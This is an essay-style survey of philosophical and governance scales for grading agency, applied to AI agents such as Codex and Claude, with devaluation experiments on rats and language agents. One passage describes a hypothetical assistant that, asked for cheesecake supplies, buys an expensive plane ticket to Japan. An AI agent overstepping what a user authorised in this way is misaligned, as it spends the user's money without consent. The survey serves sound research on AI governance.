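# Multidimensional scales of agency and where current AI agents fall on them

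## What does it mean to measure agency on several dimensions?

Agency is the capacity to act. Multidimensional scales of agency divide that capacity into separate abilities, such as pursuing goals, working without supervision, affecting the world and planning ahead, and grade a system on each one. We can then compare the scores of a bacterium, a robot vacuum cleaner and an adult human without first deciding which of them are "really" agents. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such scales since 2023, partly in response to large language models, which are neural networks that produce text and, with suitable software around them, can carry out long tasks on a computer. The scales also bear on ethics, because a system must be able to act before it can act rightly or wrongly.

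One long task shows why it is hard to give a plain yes or no. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a trial in which a developer gave Codex, the company's coding agent, an empty code repository, full access and the single job of building a design tool from scratch. Codex ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) and generated about 30,000 lines of code. By OpenAI's account, it followed the specification, checked its work and repaired failures along the way. This is a vendor's description of one experiment, so it is poor evidence of how reliably Codex does such things, but it is useful as an example.

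Whether Codex counts as an agent depends on the dimension being measured. It seems clearly to qualify if the test is working alone, since it ran for 25 hours without a human in the conversation. It also seems to qualify on planning, because a project of that size works only if later steps build on earlier ones. Its power over the world is more doubtful, because the direct product of the run was a set of files. Codex also did not choose its end goal, since a person decided that there should be a design tool. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make the same observation about current AI agents in general: people mostly supply the end goals, and the systems have freedom over sub-goals and the execution of plans. The 30,000 lines of working code don't show whether Codex had reasons of its own for anything it did.

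### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

The word "agent" had several meanings before language models arrived. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, compare two textbook definitions from computer science. Mackworth and Poole define an agent as something that acts in an environment, and their examples include worms, thermostats, companies and countries. Russell and Norvig expect an agent to operate autonomously, perceive its surroundings, persist, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. Philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson tie agency to intention, and many of them hold that an agent must act for reasons, which would exclude most of the things engineers call agents.

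Codex easily passes the thermostat test but may fail the philosophers' test outright. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) starts by defining an agent as a system that acts and does not merely behave, which prejudges neither result. It then notes that theories differ widely on what acting requires. "AI agent" is a narrower engineering label for a language model together with the software, tools and memory that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. The label describes how the system is built and leaves open whether it acts in any richer sense.

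A moral agent is a being whose own actions can be morally assessed. Semler calls it "a genuine source of moral action", meaning roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. She warns that other writers have used the term to mean having obligations, being answerable to others, deserving praise and blame, or being competent in moral matters, and that a being can have at least some of these without the others. She gives toddlers as an example of agents who are not yet moral agents, because they act but lack moral concepts.

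A moral patient is a being to which others owe moral concern. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish this from moral agency with the example of a bear that takes food from campers. The bear acts with a purpose, but nobody can sensibly blame it for theft. Torturing it for fun would still be wrong, so the bear is an agent and a moral patient but not a moral agent. Formosa and colleagues also explore the reverse case, a machine with some limited moral agency but no consciousness. On their view of patiency, others could owe such a machine nothing for its own sake. They do not claim that any such machine exists, but the possibility is enough to show that an AI system's capacity to do wrong would not by itself make it a moral patient.

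The status at issue from here on is minimal moral agency, the least demanding status at which a system's actions can be morally judged as its own. A system can have this status without being fully blameworthy. A rough human analogue is an older child who lies to a friend. Adults hold that the lie was wrong and that it was her own act, but they don't blame her the way they would blame an adult.

The words "as the system's own" cause most of the difficulty. A toaster that burns someone's hand causes harm, and a toaster with a warning light reflects its designer's concern for safety, but neither toaster has done anything right or wrong. Formosa and colleagues use these toasters to explain the first two steps of a ladder that the philosopher James Moor proposed. Artefacts on the first step merely have ethical effects, while those on the second have safeguards in their design. The third step is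 for "explicit ethical agents", which act from ethical principles after something like deliberation. The fourth adds consciousness, intentionality and free will. Minimal moral agency belongs somewhere around the third step, and Formosa and colleagues would grant even limited moral agency only to a system that could deliberate in this way in a varied range of new cases.

Language models complicate the matter because they often produce moral talk. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, grants that this output is coherent and can be evaluated normatively, but denies that the system owns any of it as a commitment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates how well a model handles morally relevant information from whether it can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. An excellent answer to an ethics question is evidence that a model handles such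 information well, but little evidence that it can act for moral reasons or be responsible for what it does.

### The model and the rest of the assembly

An AI agent is built around a language model, which on its own only takes in text and produces a likely continuation. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung argues that because such unaugmented models output only text, they lack even minimal efficacy, his term for the ability to affect the world without going through someone else.

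van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, explain how developers get from there to something that acts. They write a standing instruction which the model reads before anything else and which lists the available tools, with a command for each. The user then sets a task. The model writes text that contains one of the commands, the surrounding software runs the matching tool, and the result goes back to the model as new text, on the basis of which it writes the next command. Coscientist, a chemistry system from 2023, searched the web by writing the word GOOGLE followed by a query about reaction conditions, and later carried out the reaction in a real laboratory. The software that runs this cycle is the scaffold. Memory can be as simple as a folder of files that outlasts any one session.

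An experiment at Anthropic shows how much the scaffold matters. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may do part of a long job, but it eventually stops and waits for someone to reply. Carlini ran it inside a short shell script that starts a new session whenever the previous one ends. Each session began in a fresh environment with no context, so he had the agents keep progress files for the next session. Sixteen agents working in parallel went through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, which cost just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor. The compiler relies on an existing one, GCC, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 machines, and its own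 assembler and linker were still buggy.

The script changed nothing inside the model. If we score only the model, the version that waits for a reply and the version that carries on are the same system. If we score the model and script together, they are two systems that differ sharply in how long they work unattended. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* describes a milder device, a timer that regularly returns Codex to the same conversation with its context preserved. On Dung's scale, ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt. That reason does not apply to a system on a timer, although one may doubt that a system propels itself when a person has set the timer.

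It therefore makes sense to score the whole assembly of model, scaffold, tools and memory, since that is what edits the files and runs the experiments. However, such a score does not separate the model's contribution from that of the engineering around it, and it does not transfer to the same model in a different scaffold. Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and feedback around the model. When all sixteen agents got stuck on the same bugs in the Linux kernel and kept overwriting one another's fixes, he built a new test system that used GCC to compile most of the kernel, which narrowed down where the faults lay and let the agents make progress again. Some of the agents' apparent persistence was due to his engineering.

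People don't count as part of the assembly, because Dung measures both autonomy and efficacy by how much a system does without them. Their legal or professional responsibility is a separate matter. In its account of a 12-hour run in which Codex rewrote a software build tool, OpenAI stresses that humans remain fully accountable for every line of code that ships. That accountability doesn't lower the agent's score for having written the code.

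### One line or several scales

Under a threshold account of agency, something is an agent if and only if it meets every condition on a list. In a typical example, quoted by Symons and Abumusab, Kenneth Himma defines an agent as something that can have intentional mental states capable of directly causing a performance. Himma thinks that having such states presupposes consciousness.

Symons and Abumusab object to strict definitions of agency for two reasons. Such definitions are hard to reconcile with the fact that infants, apes and people with some cognitive disabilities plainly do things on purpose, and they hinder practical work. Suppose a Tesla crashes while on autopilot. To apportion blame between driver and developer, an investigator has to know which decisions the software made and how competent it was to make them in those conditions, even if nobody thinks of blaming the car. Competence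 will vary from one capacity to another. An anti-lock braking system adjusts the brakes faster than any driver could consciously manage. A self-driving car may cope well on a highway and worse in a crowded city centre, and it may adapt poorly to the different ways in which drivers in Lisbon and San Francisco make room for an ambulance.

The car example is a good argument for measuring capacities separately. A defender of Himma might reply that one can accept this argument without being sceptical about thresholds. That reply is strong, because an investigator could record everything that the software controlled without calling any of it agency.

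van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold on other grounds. They agree that the older definitions copy human agency too closely and shut out most animals. But they see a "categorical difference" between having some agent-like qualities and being an agent, and they locate its importance in how people respond. The owner of a cat that pushes things off tables stops leaving mugs there. People rely on machines without trusting them, and if language models merely have agent-like qualities, the fail-safes should stay in place. On their own threshold, things must be "up to" the system, in a way that depends on what it has individually learned, on its repertoire of possible actions and on its environment, all of which its actions change in turn. It must also form new goals while pursuing the ones it began with, as a capuchin monkey does when it has learned to open food with a stone and starts trying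 the stone on other objects.

They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, though they allowed that some simulated characters might qualify inside their simulation. That conclusion now holds better in some respects than in others. Carlini's agents often kept notes on failed approaches and remaining tasks, which is a limited form of the individual history that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil ask for. New goals are harder to find in his account, because the agents picked their own next sub-task but were always working towards the compiler.

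Their argument from trust is also weaker than it looks, because trust comes in degrees. An employer may let a new hire order supplies long before letting her sign contracts. Deciding whether to remove a fail-safe does require a threshold, but people can set one on a scale even where the underlying capacity has no natural break. Symons and Abumusab take no position on whether *moral* agency needs a threshold, but they think it is right, in debates about moral responsibility, to ask whether an artefact passes one. So one can consistently hold that agency varies along several dimensions and that moral agency begins at a threshold set by the rule for combining the scores.

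Dung likens his approach to earlier multidimensional accounts of animal consciousness by Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) and by himself and Albert Newen (2023). The appeal in both fields is that two systems can be compared without ranking one above the other. Dung represents a system's agency profile as a point in a space with one axis for each dimension. He counts one system as having more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every axis and higher on some. A cat and Codex probably cannot be ranked in this way, because the cat starts moving without a prompt and acts directly on the physical world, while Codex can keep a software project on track for a day. Chai and Railton are similarly permissive about much simpler systems. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, and they see little reason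 to deny that it is an agent as long as one attends to how limited its profile is.

The levels on Dung's dimensions are ordinal, meaning that they are ranked but have no fixed distance between them. The step from none to minimal may be larger or smaller than the step from minimal to high, so we can compare levels as higher or lower but have no basis for averaging them. Chai and Railton instead describe each dimension as potentially continuous, which would allow finer grading if someone found a unit to measure it in.

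## Which scales of agency have been proposed, and how do they differ?

Several current scales grew out of concerns about harm. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) identified four characteristics associated with greater agency, especially when one system combines them. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions that reach far ahead. The list was meant to describe algorithmic systems, not to define human agency.

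In the same year, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, graded a system's "agenticness" by how hard and how varied its goals are, how complex an environment it can cope with, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how reliably it reaches its goals with little supervision. The paper also discusses who should have prevented the harm when an AI agent goes wrong. In one example, a user tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer, the company that deployed the system, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase.

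Later authors borrowed from both lists but wanted their scales for other jobs, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

### Scales for comparing animals, people and machines

Dung uses five dimensions to describe how agency differs between a bacterium, a cat, a person and a chess engine. They are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and "intentionality", his name for the capacity to act for reasons.

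A system has minimal goal-directedness if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when disturbed. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung counts a system as having a goal when attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. Bacteria meet this standard because they reliably avoid noxious stimuli. A chess engine does too, because we can sometimes anticipate its moves by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't consistently seek any state, and supposing that it wants to get the sums right doesn't help us predict its output better. High goal-directedness also requires a system to represent how valuable different outcomes are, represent separately which actions lead to which outcomes, and choose the action with the highest expected value. A system that acts from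 habit lacks this, because it has only learned that certain actions tend to have good results in certain situations.

Dung defines minimal autonomy as the ability to start acting without someone's invitation. High autonomy also requires that a system rely more on what it has learned and less on what its designer or its genes supplied. Efficacy is lowest when humans carry out every action, higher when they only supervise, and highest when they have no role. Planning begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means pursuing an outcome because it makes a later one possible. It increases with how far ahead a system can plan. Intentionality requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons as reasons and to endorse or revise them. Dung thinks having both is enough, but leaves open whether a system could come to own its reasons in some less sophisticated way.

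Dung makes minimal goal-directedness a condition for scoring above zero on any other dimension. A robot that picked its movements at random might move about and knock things over without help, but he would not credit it with autonomy or efficacy, because its independence would serve no purpose. Once this condition is met, any combination of scores on the other four dimensions is conceptually possible. He accepts, for example, that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on everything else.

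Dung supports the account by claiming six virtues for it:

1. Origin-neutrality: both evolution and engineering could produce agents.
2. Multiple realizability: brains and silicon could both support agency.
3. Epistemic distinctiveness: agency explains things that sentience, cognition or intelligence does not already explain.
4. Faithfulness to established usage: earlier researchers had already linked each dimension to agency.
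5. Determinacy: for most beings there is a fact about how far they are agents, and evidence can bear on it.
6. Informativeness: a profile conveys more than a yes or no.

He is neutral about what these virtues prove. Someone who thinks agency has a real nature can treat the account's usefulness as evidence that it is true, while a pragmatist can treat usefulness as all that matters.

Some details of Dung's account are in tension with the list. He credits planning only where the sensitivity to instrumental value is learned, so the source of a behaviour affects the score. He can reply that origin-neutrality concerns the origin of the system, and that evolved and engineered systems can both learn. His wording fits that reply, because he asks how far a system is able to make linked decisions, whereas Chan and colleagues ask how far developers designed or trained it to make them. It is harder to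 show that agency is distinct from intelligence, because he also expects planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence. His best evidence that they are distinct is the bacterium, which has a little agency and, as far as anyone can tell, no intelligence.

Almost any sensible multidimensional scale would have most of these virtues, so they are a good reason to prefer profiles to a yes-or-no test but a much weaker reason to prefer Dung's five dimensions to a rival list.

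Dung also keeps consciousness out of the definitions. None of the five dimensions conceptually requires experience, so an unconscious being with the maximum score on all of them is conceivable. Dung treats whether the laws of nature allow such a being as an open empirical question. He separates agency from consciousness because consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, which would make a definition of agency that relied on it just as hard to apply, and because separate concepts can explain different things. To keep consciousness out of the fifth dimension, intentionality, Dung has to assume that a system can act for reasons without experiencing anything. He admits that this is controversial, and a philosopher who rejects it could accept the other four dimensions and still refuse to give an unconscious machine any score for intentionality.

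Chai and Railton, who are interested in how agency and intelligence develop together, list seven capacities. Representation is detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours. Goal-directedness is having or acquiring goals and putting energy or thought into achieving them. Expectation combines these two by assigning an expected value to each available behaviour. Decision-making is selecting and starting a behaviour based on those values or something else. Planning and self-monitoring extends this to sequences of actions. Learning is noticing when things don't go as expected and revising the expectations. Autonomy is doing all of this more or less without outside control.

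One of Chai and Railton's examples is an agent that a user asks to buy a cinema ticket for a given evening. The agent works out what it needs to know, looks up film schedules and reviews unprompted, considers what the user has liked before, and buys the ticket. Each step depends on the one before, so Chai and Railton describe the seven capacities as a connected "functional kind", a set that lets a system accomplish certain tasks by working together. They emphasise why the capacities so often occur together, whereas Dung focuses on how the dimensions can vary independently. Both can be right, since capacities that are separable in principle may still develop together.

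Chai and Railton's list is longer than Dung's but is not simply an extension of it. Expectation and decision-making are roughly the steps that Dung includes in high goal-directedness, and efficacy is not among the seven capacities. They address efficacy by sorting AI agents into three types: digital agents, which perceive and act only on computers; embodied agents, such as robots; and, between these, perceptual agents, which observe the physical world but act on it mainly through digital channels. They also mention capacities that more sophisticated agents need, including episodic memory, self-reflection, an understanding of other minds, and self-regulation in light of norms. They don't define levels for the seven core capacities, so two researchers who agreed on every fact about the ticket-buying agent could still give it different scores.

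### Scales for describing and regulating AI systems

Regulators need a scale that is easier to apply, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel began by comparing seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science, published between 1995 and 2024. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they adapted its levels from the standard for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity is how well a system can break a goal into parts and then order and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle, from a single game to everything the human mind can do.

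Each dimension helps answer a practical question. Autonomy indicates how closely people should monitor a system, and efficacy how much harm it could do. Goal complexity affects how easily anyone can check that the system is doing what they want. A summary is easy to compare with one written by a person, but there may be nothing to compare with a plan that trades off several aims over months. Generality helps determine whether the rules for one industry are enough. Because the scale is meant for these practical questions, it can be applied without asking whether anything in the system resembles human thought, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly say their account does not require. Their example is a robot that finds its way around a room without having humanlike beliefs about it.

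*Nature* published a version of the framework in August 2026 under the title "Agentic profiles for effective AI governance". The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library, an online collection of work on governance, lists the same four dimensions and again states that the paper gives gradations for each. It is worded a little more confidently, referring to guidance for developers and policymakers where the 2025 abstract refers to an "opportunity to develop governance approaches".

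Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes minimum requirements for agency and a scale for systems that meet them, so that researchers can understand one another when they use the word. Bent cites two papers from the same conference, one of which uses "agents" to mean language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other to mean programs that learn to play hide and seek. To count as an agent, a system must make a measurable and lasting difference to its environment, pursue goals through plans of several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Simple chatbots, image classifiers and old-fashioned expert systems do not qualify. Systems that do are rated as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed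 behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

A simple machine that sought out light and avoided obstacles but could not plan would fail Bent's entrance test, whereas Chai and Railton would give it a low agency profile, as they do the sponge larva. Bent is stricter because a label that covers nearly everything would not help two researchers find out whether they are studying the same thing.

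In the most unusual proposal, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) want to control a system's agency as well as measure it. Their three dimensions are preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without stopping to ask) and goal persistence (how determinedly it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail). They hope to measure each dimension with a probe, a simple statistical tool trained to detect a property in the language model's internal activity. An operator would set a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension, and the software would adjust the internal activity until the probe's reading matched the target.

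Earlier work gives this proposal some support. Chen and colleagues (2024) used such probes to find and alter a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in charge of critical infrastructure could be set high on goal persistence and low on the other two dimensions, while a research assistant could have more independence. However, they report no experiments, and it is only a hypothesis that a probe could read goal persistence as well as it reads a user's apparent age. They also propose a unit, which Chai and Railton's continuous dimensions lack. One step of adjustment shifts the probe's reading by one standard deviation on a set of calibration tasks. This unit measures the probe's response, not how much more agency a system has after one step.

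### Where the scales agree and where only the words do

The table shows roughly how the dimensions of the seven scales correspond. Where a scale covers something under another dimension instead of giving it its own, the cell names that dimension.

| Scale | Goals | Working without direction | Effect on the world | Planning and continuity | Learning | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | goal-directedness | underspecification | directness of impact | long-term planning | none | none |
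| Shavit and colleagues | goal complexity | independent execution | none | within environmental complexity | adaptability | environmental complexity |
| Dung | goal-directedness | autonomy | efficacy | planning | within autonomy and planning | intentionality (acting for reasons) |
| Chai and Railton | goal-directedness | autonomy | none | planning and self-monitoring | learning | representation, expectation, decision-making |
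| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | goal complexity | autonomy | efficacy | within goal complexity | none | generality |
| Bent | goal-directed behaviour | autonomy | environmental interaction | temporal coherence | learning and adaptation | none |
| Boddy and Joseph | goal persistence | independent operation | none | none | none | preference rigidity |

Every scale covers goals and working without direction, but they don't all assess the latter in the same way. Dung denies ChatGPT even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 out of 5 because it composes an answer by itself once it has a prompt. They agree on the facts, but Dung considers whether the system can start by itself, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider how much direction it needs after it has started.

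Other authors add different senses of autonomy. Bent emphasises recovering from errors, so a drone that finds another way to inspect a site when a sensor breaks scores higher than a trading program that merely halts. Boddy and Joseph count not asking for clarification as part of autonomy. All of these are forms of operational autonomy, which is working without step-by-step direction or supervision. Philosophers often use "autonomy" to mean self-governance, which is directing one's conduct by ends or principles that one can examine, endorse and revise. Dung's autonomy dimension does not measure self-governance, and the nearest thing to it on his scale is intentionality.

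The term "efficacy" is even less reliable. On Dung's scale, a language model that only produces text has none, while a program playing a video game has a little because it acts on a virtual world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count effects that pass through human intermediaries. They give AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, a 1 because it can affect nothing outside the game, and ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide. The two scales therefore rank game-playing programs and chatbots in opposite orders, and each order makes sense for its purpose. A regulator has good reason to worry about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to millions of people, even though patients choose whether to follow it. But that choice matters a great deal if we want to know what the system has done by its own action.

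Authors also sometimes put the same characteristic under different headings. Dung takes his efficacy dimension from the "directness of impact" of Chan and colleagues. Bent pairs directness of impact with the "independent execution" of Shavit and colleagues and treats both as descriptions of autonomous achievement. The pairing is understandable, because an action without human mediation is also one without human help. But a system that works unsupervised for a day and produces only an unread report has executed its task independently with little direct impact.

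The scales differ on whether inflexibility raises or lowers a system's score. Boddy and Joseph count fixed preferences as a sign of more agency. Dung gives cats high autonomy partly because they acquire new preferences over their lives, and he gives the top score on his intentionality dimension to beings that can reconsider their reasons. Chai and Railton likewise associate built-in responses with less flexible agents. A very stubborn system could therefore score near the top of Boddy and Joseph's scale and much lower on the others. Measuring stubbornness makes sense for Boddy and Joseph because they want to identify what makes a system hard to control.

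Researchers also disagree about whether to separate agency from intelligence. Boddy and Joseph object that existing tests of AI agents mostly measure how many tasks a system completes, which confuses how capable it is with how much of an agent it is. Dung also wants to keep the two apart. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, but not entirely consistently, since their goal complexity depends partly on how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality one of their four dimensions, although they concede that it is not explicit in all seven of the definitions they started from. Chai and Railton would probably not mind the overlap, since they think that agency and intelligence evolved together and that acting is one of the main ways of learning. Even so, breadth of skill seems the wrong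 test of whether a system is an agent, since a surgeon who can only operate is no less an agent than a general practitioner.

Of the seven scales, only Dung's has a separate dimension for acting for reasons, which is the most conspicuous omission from the others. Chai and Railton come closest, listing self-reflection and self-regulation as further capacities. The rest leave it out on purpose or have no use for it. Chan and colleagues ask only whether a system acts *as if* its makers had given it an objective. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness and self-motivation, and generally assume that people will set the goals. Bent avoids the word "agency" because it suggests acting intentionally within a social or moral framework. Dung sets aside the literature on moral agency because he considers acting for moral reasons a special case that agency in general does not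 require. So even the highest score on any of these scales, including Dung's, would not show whether a system can act for moral reasons.

The phrase "moral agency" can be misleading. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found two main ways of classifying agentic AI. They label one "moral agency", but explain it as acting on behalf of a particular person or body (the principal), as an estate agent does. A system can have this legal and economic relationship without being able to do right or wrong.

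### The systems that have scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate their scale with four systems, to which the 2025 preprint gives these levels.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without human oversight, but people start and end its games, and its only goal is to win. ChatGPT-3.5 can respond sensibly to complicated requests on many subjects, but someone else has to act on its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools can operate a computer and carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, so it scores higher on three dimensions. Waymo's car can do little except drive, but it moves through real traffic, where it cannot undo a mistake,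 and it has to balance safety, speed and comfort.

These scores are the judgements of two experts applying their own definitions, and some are debatable. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, a level they define by the ability to break a complex goal into subgoals. Yet they also say it lacks the kind of reasoning needed to do this when a goal is complex enough. They acknowledge that measuring the dimensions consistently will take further work.

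If we apply Dung's rule for comparing profiles to these numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, because it scores at least as high as each of them on every dimension and higher on at least one. Waymo's car also has more agency than AlphaGo, but it can't be ranked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it scores higher on autonomy and efficacy and lower on generality. The ranking depends on which dimensions are included. If we remove generality, which is not on Dung's own list, the car ranks above all three of the other systems.

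Most of the scored systems are now too old to represent current AI agents. AlphaGo is a specialist system that predates language-model agents. ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and had no tools in the form that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only one of the four that was a language-model agent in the present sense, and the runs of Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 were far longer than anything its profile describes. Waymo's car is still a useful comparison for physical action, but its score can't be used to judge language-model agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools, memory or reasoning abilities can change a system's profile even when the underlying model stays the same, and they recommend regularly reassessing each system as people actually use it.

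Bent's examples are similarly dated. They include the "generative agents" of Park and colleagues (2023), simulated characters that form plans and remember one another in a virtual town called Smallville. Bent rates them intermediate on goal-directed behaviour and learning, and between intermediate and advanced on the other three dimensions. A typical language-model personal assistant is rated intermediate on everything except learning, where it only reaches the threshold. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner matches the assistant on autonomy and temporal coherence. Only an autonomous scientific researcher, which Bent presents as theoretical, is rated advanced on all five dimensions. Bent calls all four assessments illustrative.

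The assistant's low score for learning most needs revisiting. In the July 2026 update of their paper, Chai and Railton describe methods that let agents adapt their reasoning and decisions during a task, and they say that most modern agents already have components for memory and continual adaptation. This does not show that every assistant on the market learns well from experience, but a score based on assistants that could do little more than update a list of preferences no longer describes the best available systems. For the same reason, Dung's remarks about language models should be read more narrowly. He observed that a chatbot can hardly plan far ahead if it cannot carry knowledge from one conversation to the next. This is still true of such chatbots, but Carlini's agents overcame the limitation using only their progress files.

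## Should a system be scored by its behaviour or by its inner workings?

A score on any of these dimensions can rest on behavioural or architectural evidence. Behavioural evidence is what a system does, especially when a tester changes its situation. Architectural evidence is how the system works inside, including its algorithm, its training and the internal activity that leads to each output. The two can support different scores because different mechanisms can produce the same action. For example, a commuter who buys coffee at the same kiosk every morning may want coffee or may just be following a routine, and the purchase looks the same either way.

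Psychologists call the first kind of control goal-directed. They call the second habitual because a familiar situation triggers the action, regardless of how much the person now values the outcome. Dung's high level of goal-directedness requires goal-directed control, so watching the commuter buy coffee isn't enough to assign that score.

### Outcome devaluation

Animal psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions with an experiment called outcome devaluation. They train an action, make its reward worthless, and see whether the action stops. Bouton (2021) describes the usual version in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then give it pellets without the lever and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so it learns to dislike the pellets. Finally, they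 let it press the lever again, this time without delivering pellets. A control group receives the same pellets and injections on separate days, so those rats get just as sick without learning to dislike the food.

The last step has to take place without pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. A rat that presses less than the controls is using its knowledge of the outcome, while one that presses just as much is acting from habit, even though it would refuse a pellet.

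Researchers can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a test in which mice had 45 minutes with either the flavour they had worked for or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

Training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, but this depends on more than the amount of practice. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although other procedures can create a habit in about 360. Habits formed when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half did. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain. He also reports that an unexpected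 reward or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control. A devaluation test therefore describes one action, in one setting, after one history of training, which is not enough to label a whole animal or AI agent "habitual".

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, extend the idea to any change in the consequences of acting. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If someone replaced his lawn with grass that needs less water and he then watered less, that would be evidence that the consequences drive his behaviour. They propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, how many changes in its environment it can handle, and how readily it adapts to a new goal. These measures don't require a particular mechanism, but they do require a specified timescale, because a species can also adapt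 to the cold by evolving thicker fur, which is very different from putting on a coat.

### Devaluation tests for language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a close machine equivalent of the rat experiment, though they have not run it. They aim to compare theories of compulsive behaviour, but the design would also work for scoring goal-directedness. The experimenters would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, rewarding them for responding to certain cues. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies that it is now worthless. Finally, they would test both copies without feedback, for the same reason the rats receive no pellets.

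Schulz and Scheuber think the agent's behaviour would be weak evidence by itself, because such a simple task can be solved in many ways. They would also test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. If the agent's habitual and goal-directed components can be told apart, they would then disable the pathway in the network that leads straight from cue to response. If the agent stopped working for the worthless outcome, that pathway was probably overriding its knowledge.

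The closest experiment so far changes the task instead of the reward. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through household, science and shopping tasks in simulated environments. They gave each agent a new task that made its next recorded action unsuitable, and left the rest of the context unchanged. If an agent had been about to choose a blue product and the new task was to choose a red one, still choosing blue counted as persistence. Persistence rose in most settings as the researchers fine-tuned open models on recorded examples of successful work.

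One model trained in this way correctly restated its new task, which was to put two cellphones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This is fairly similar to the rat that presses for food it would refuse, since in both cases information about the goal is available but does not control the action. One difference is that the pellets lost their value to the rat itself, while the model's task changed because somebody else rewrote its instructions. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Further training can also change the persistence. Liu and colleagues developed a method that penalises a model for becoming less sensitive to the task, and it raised one model's average success in unfamiliar settings from 42.5% to 47.6%.

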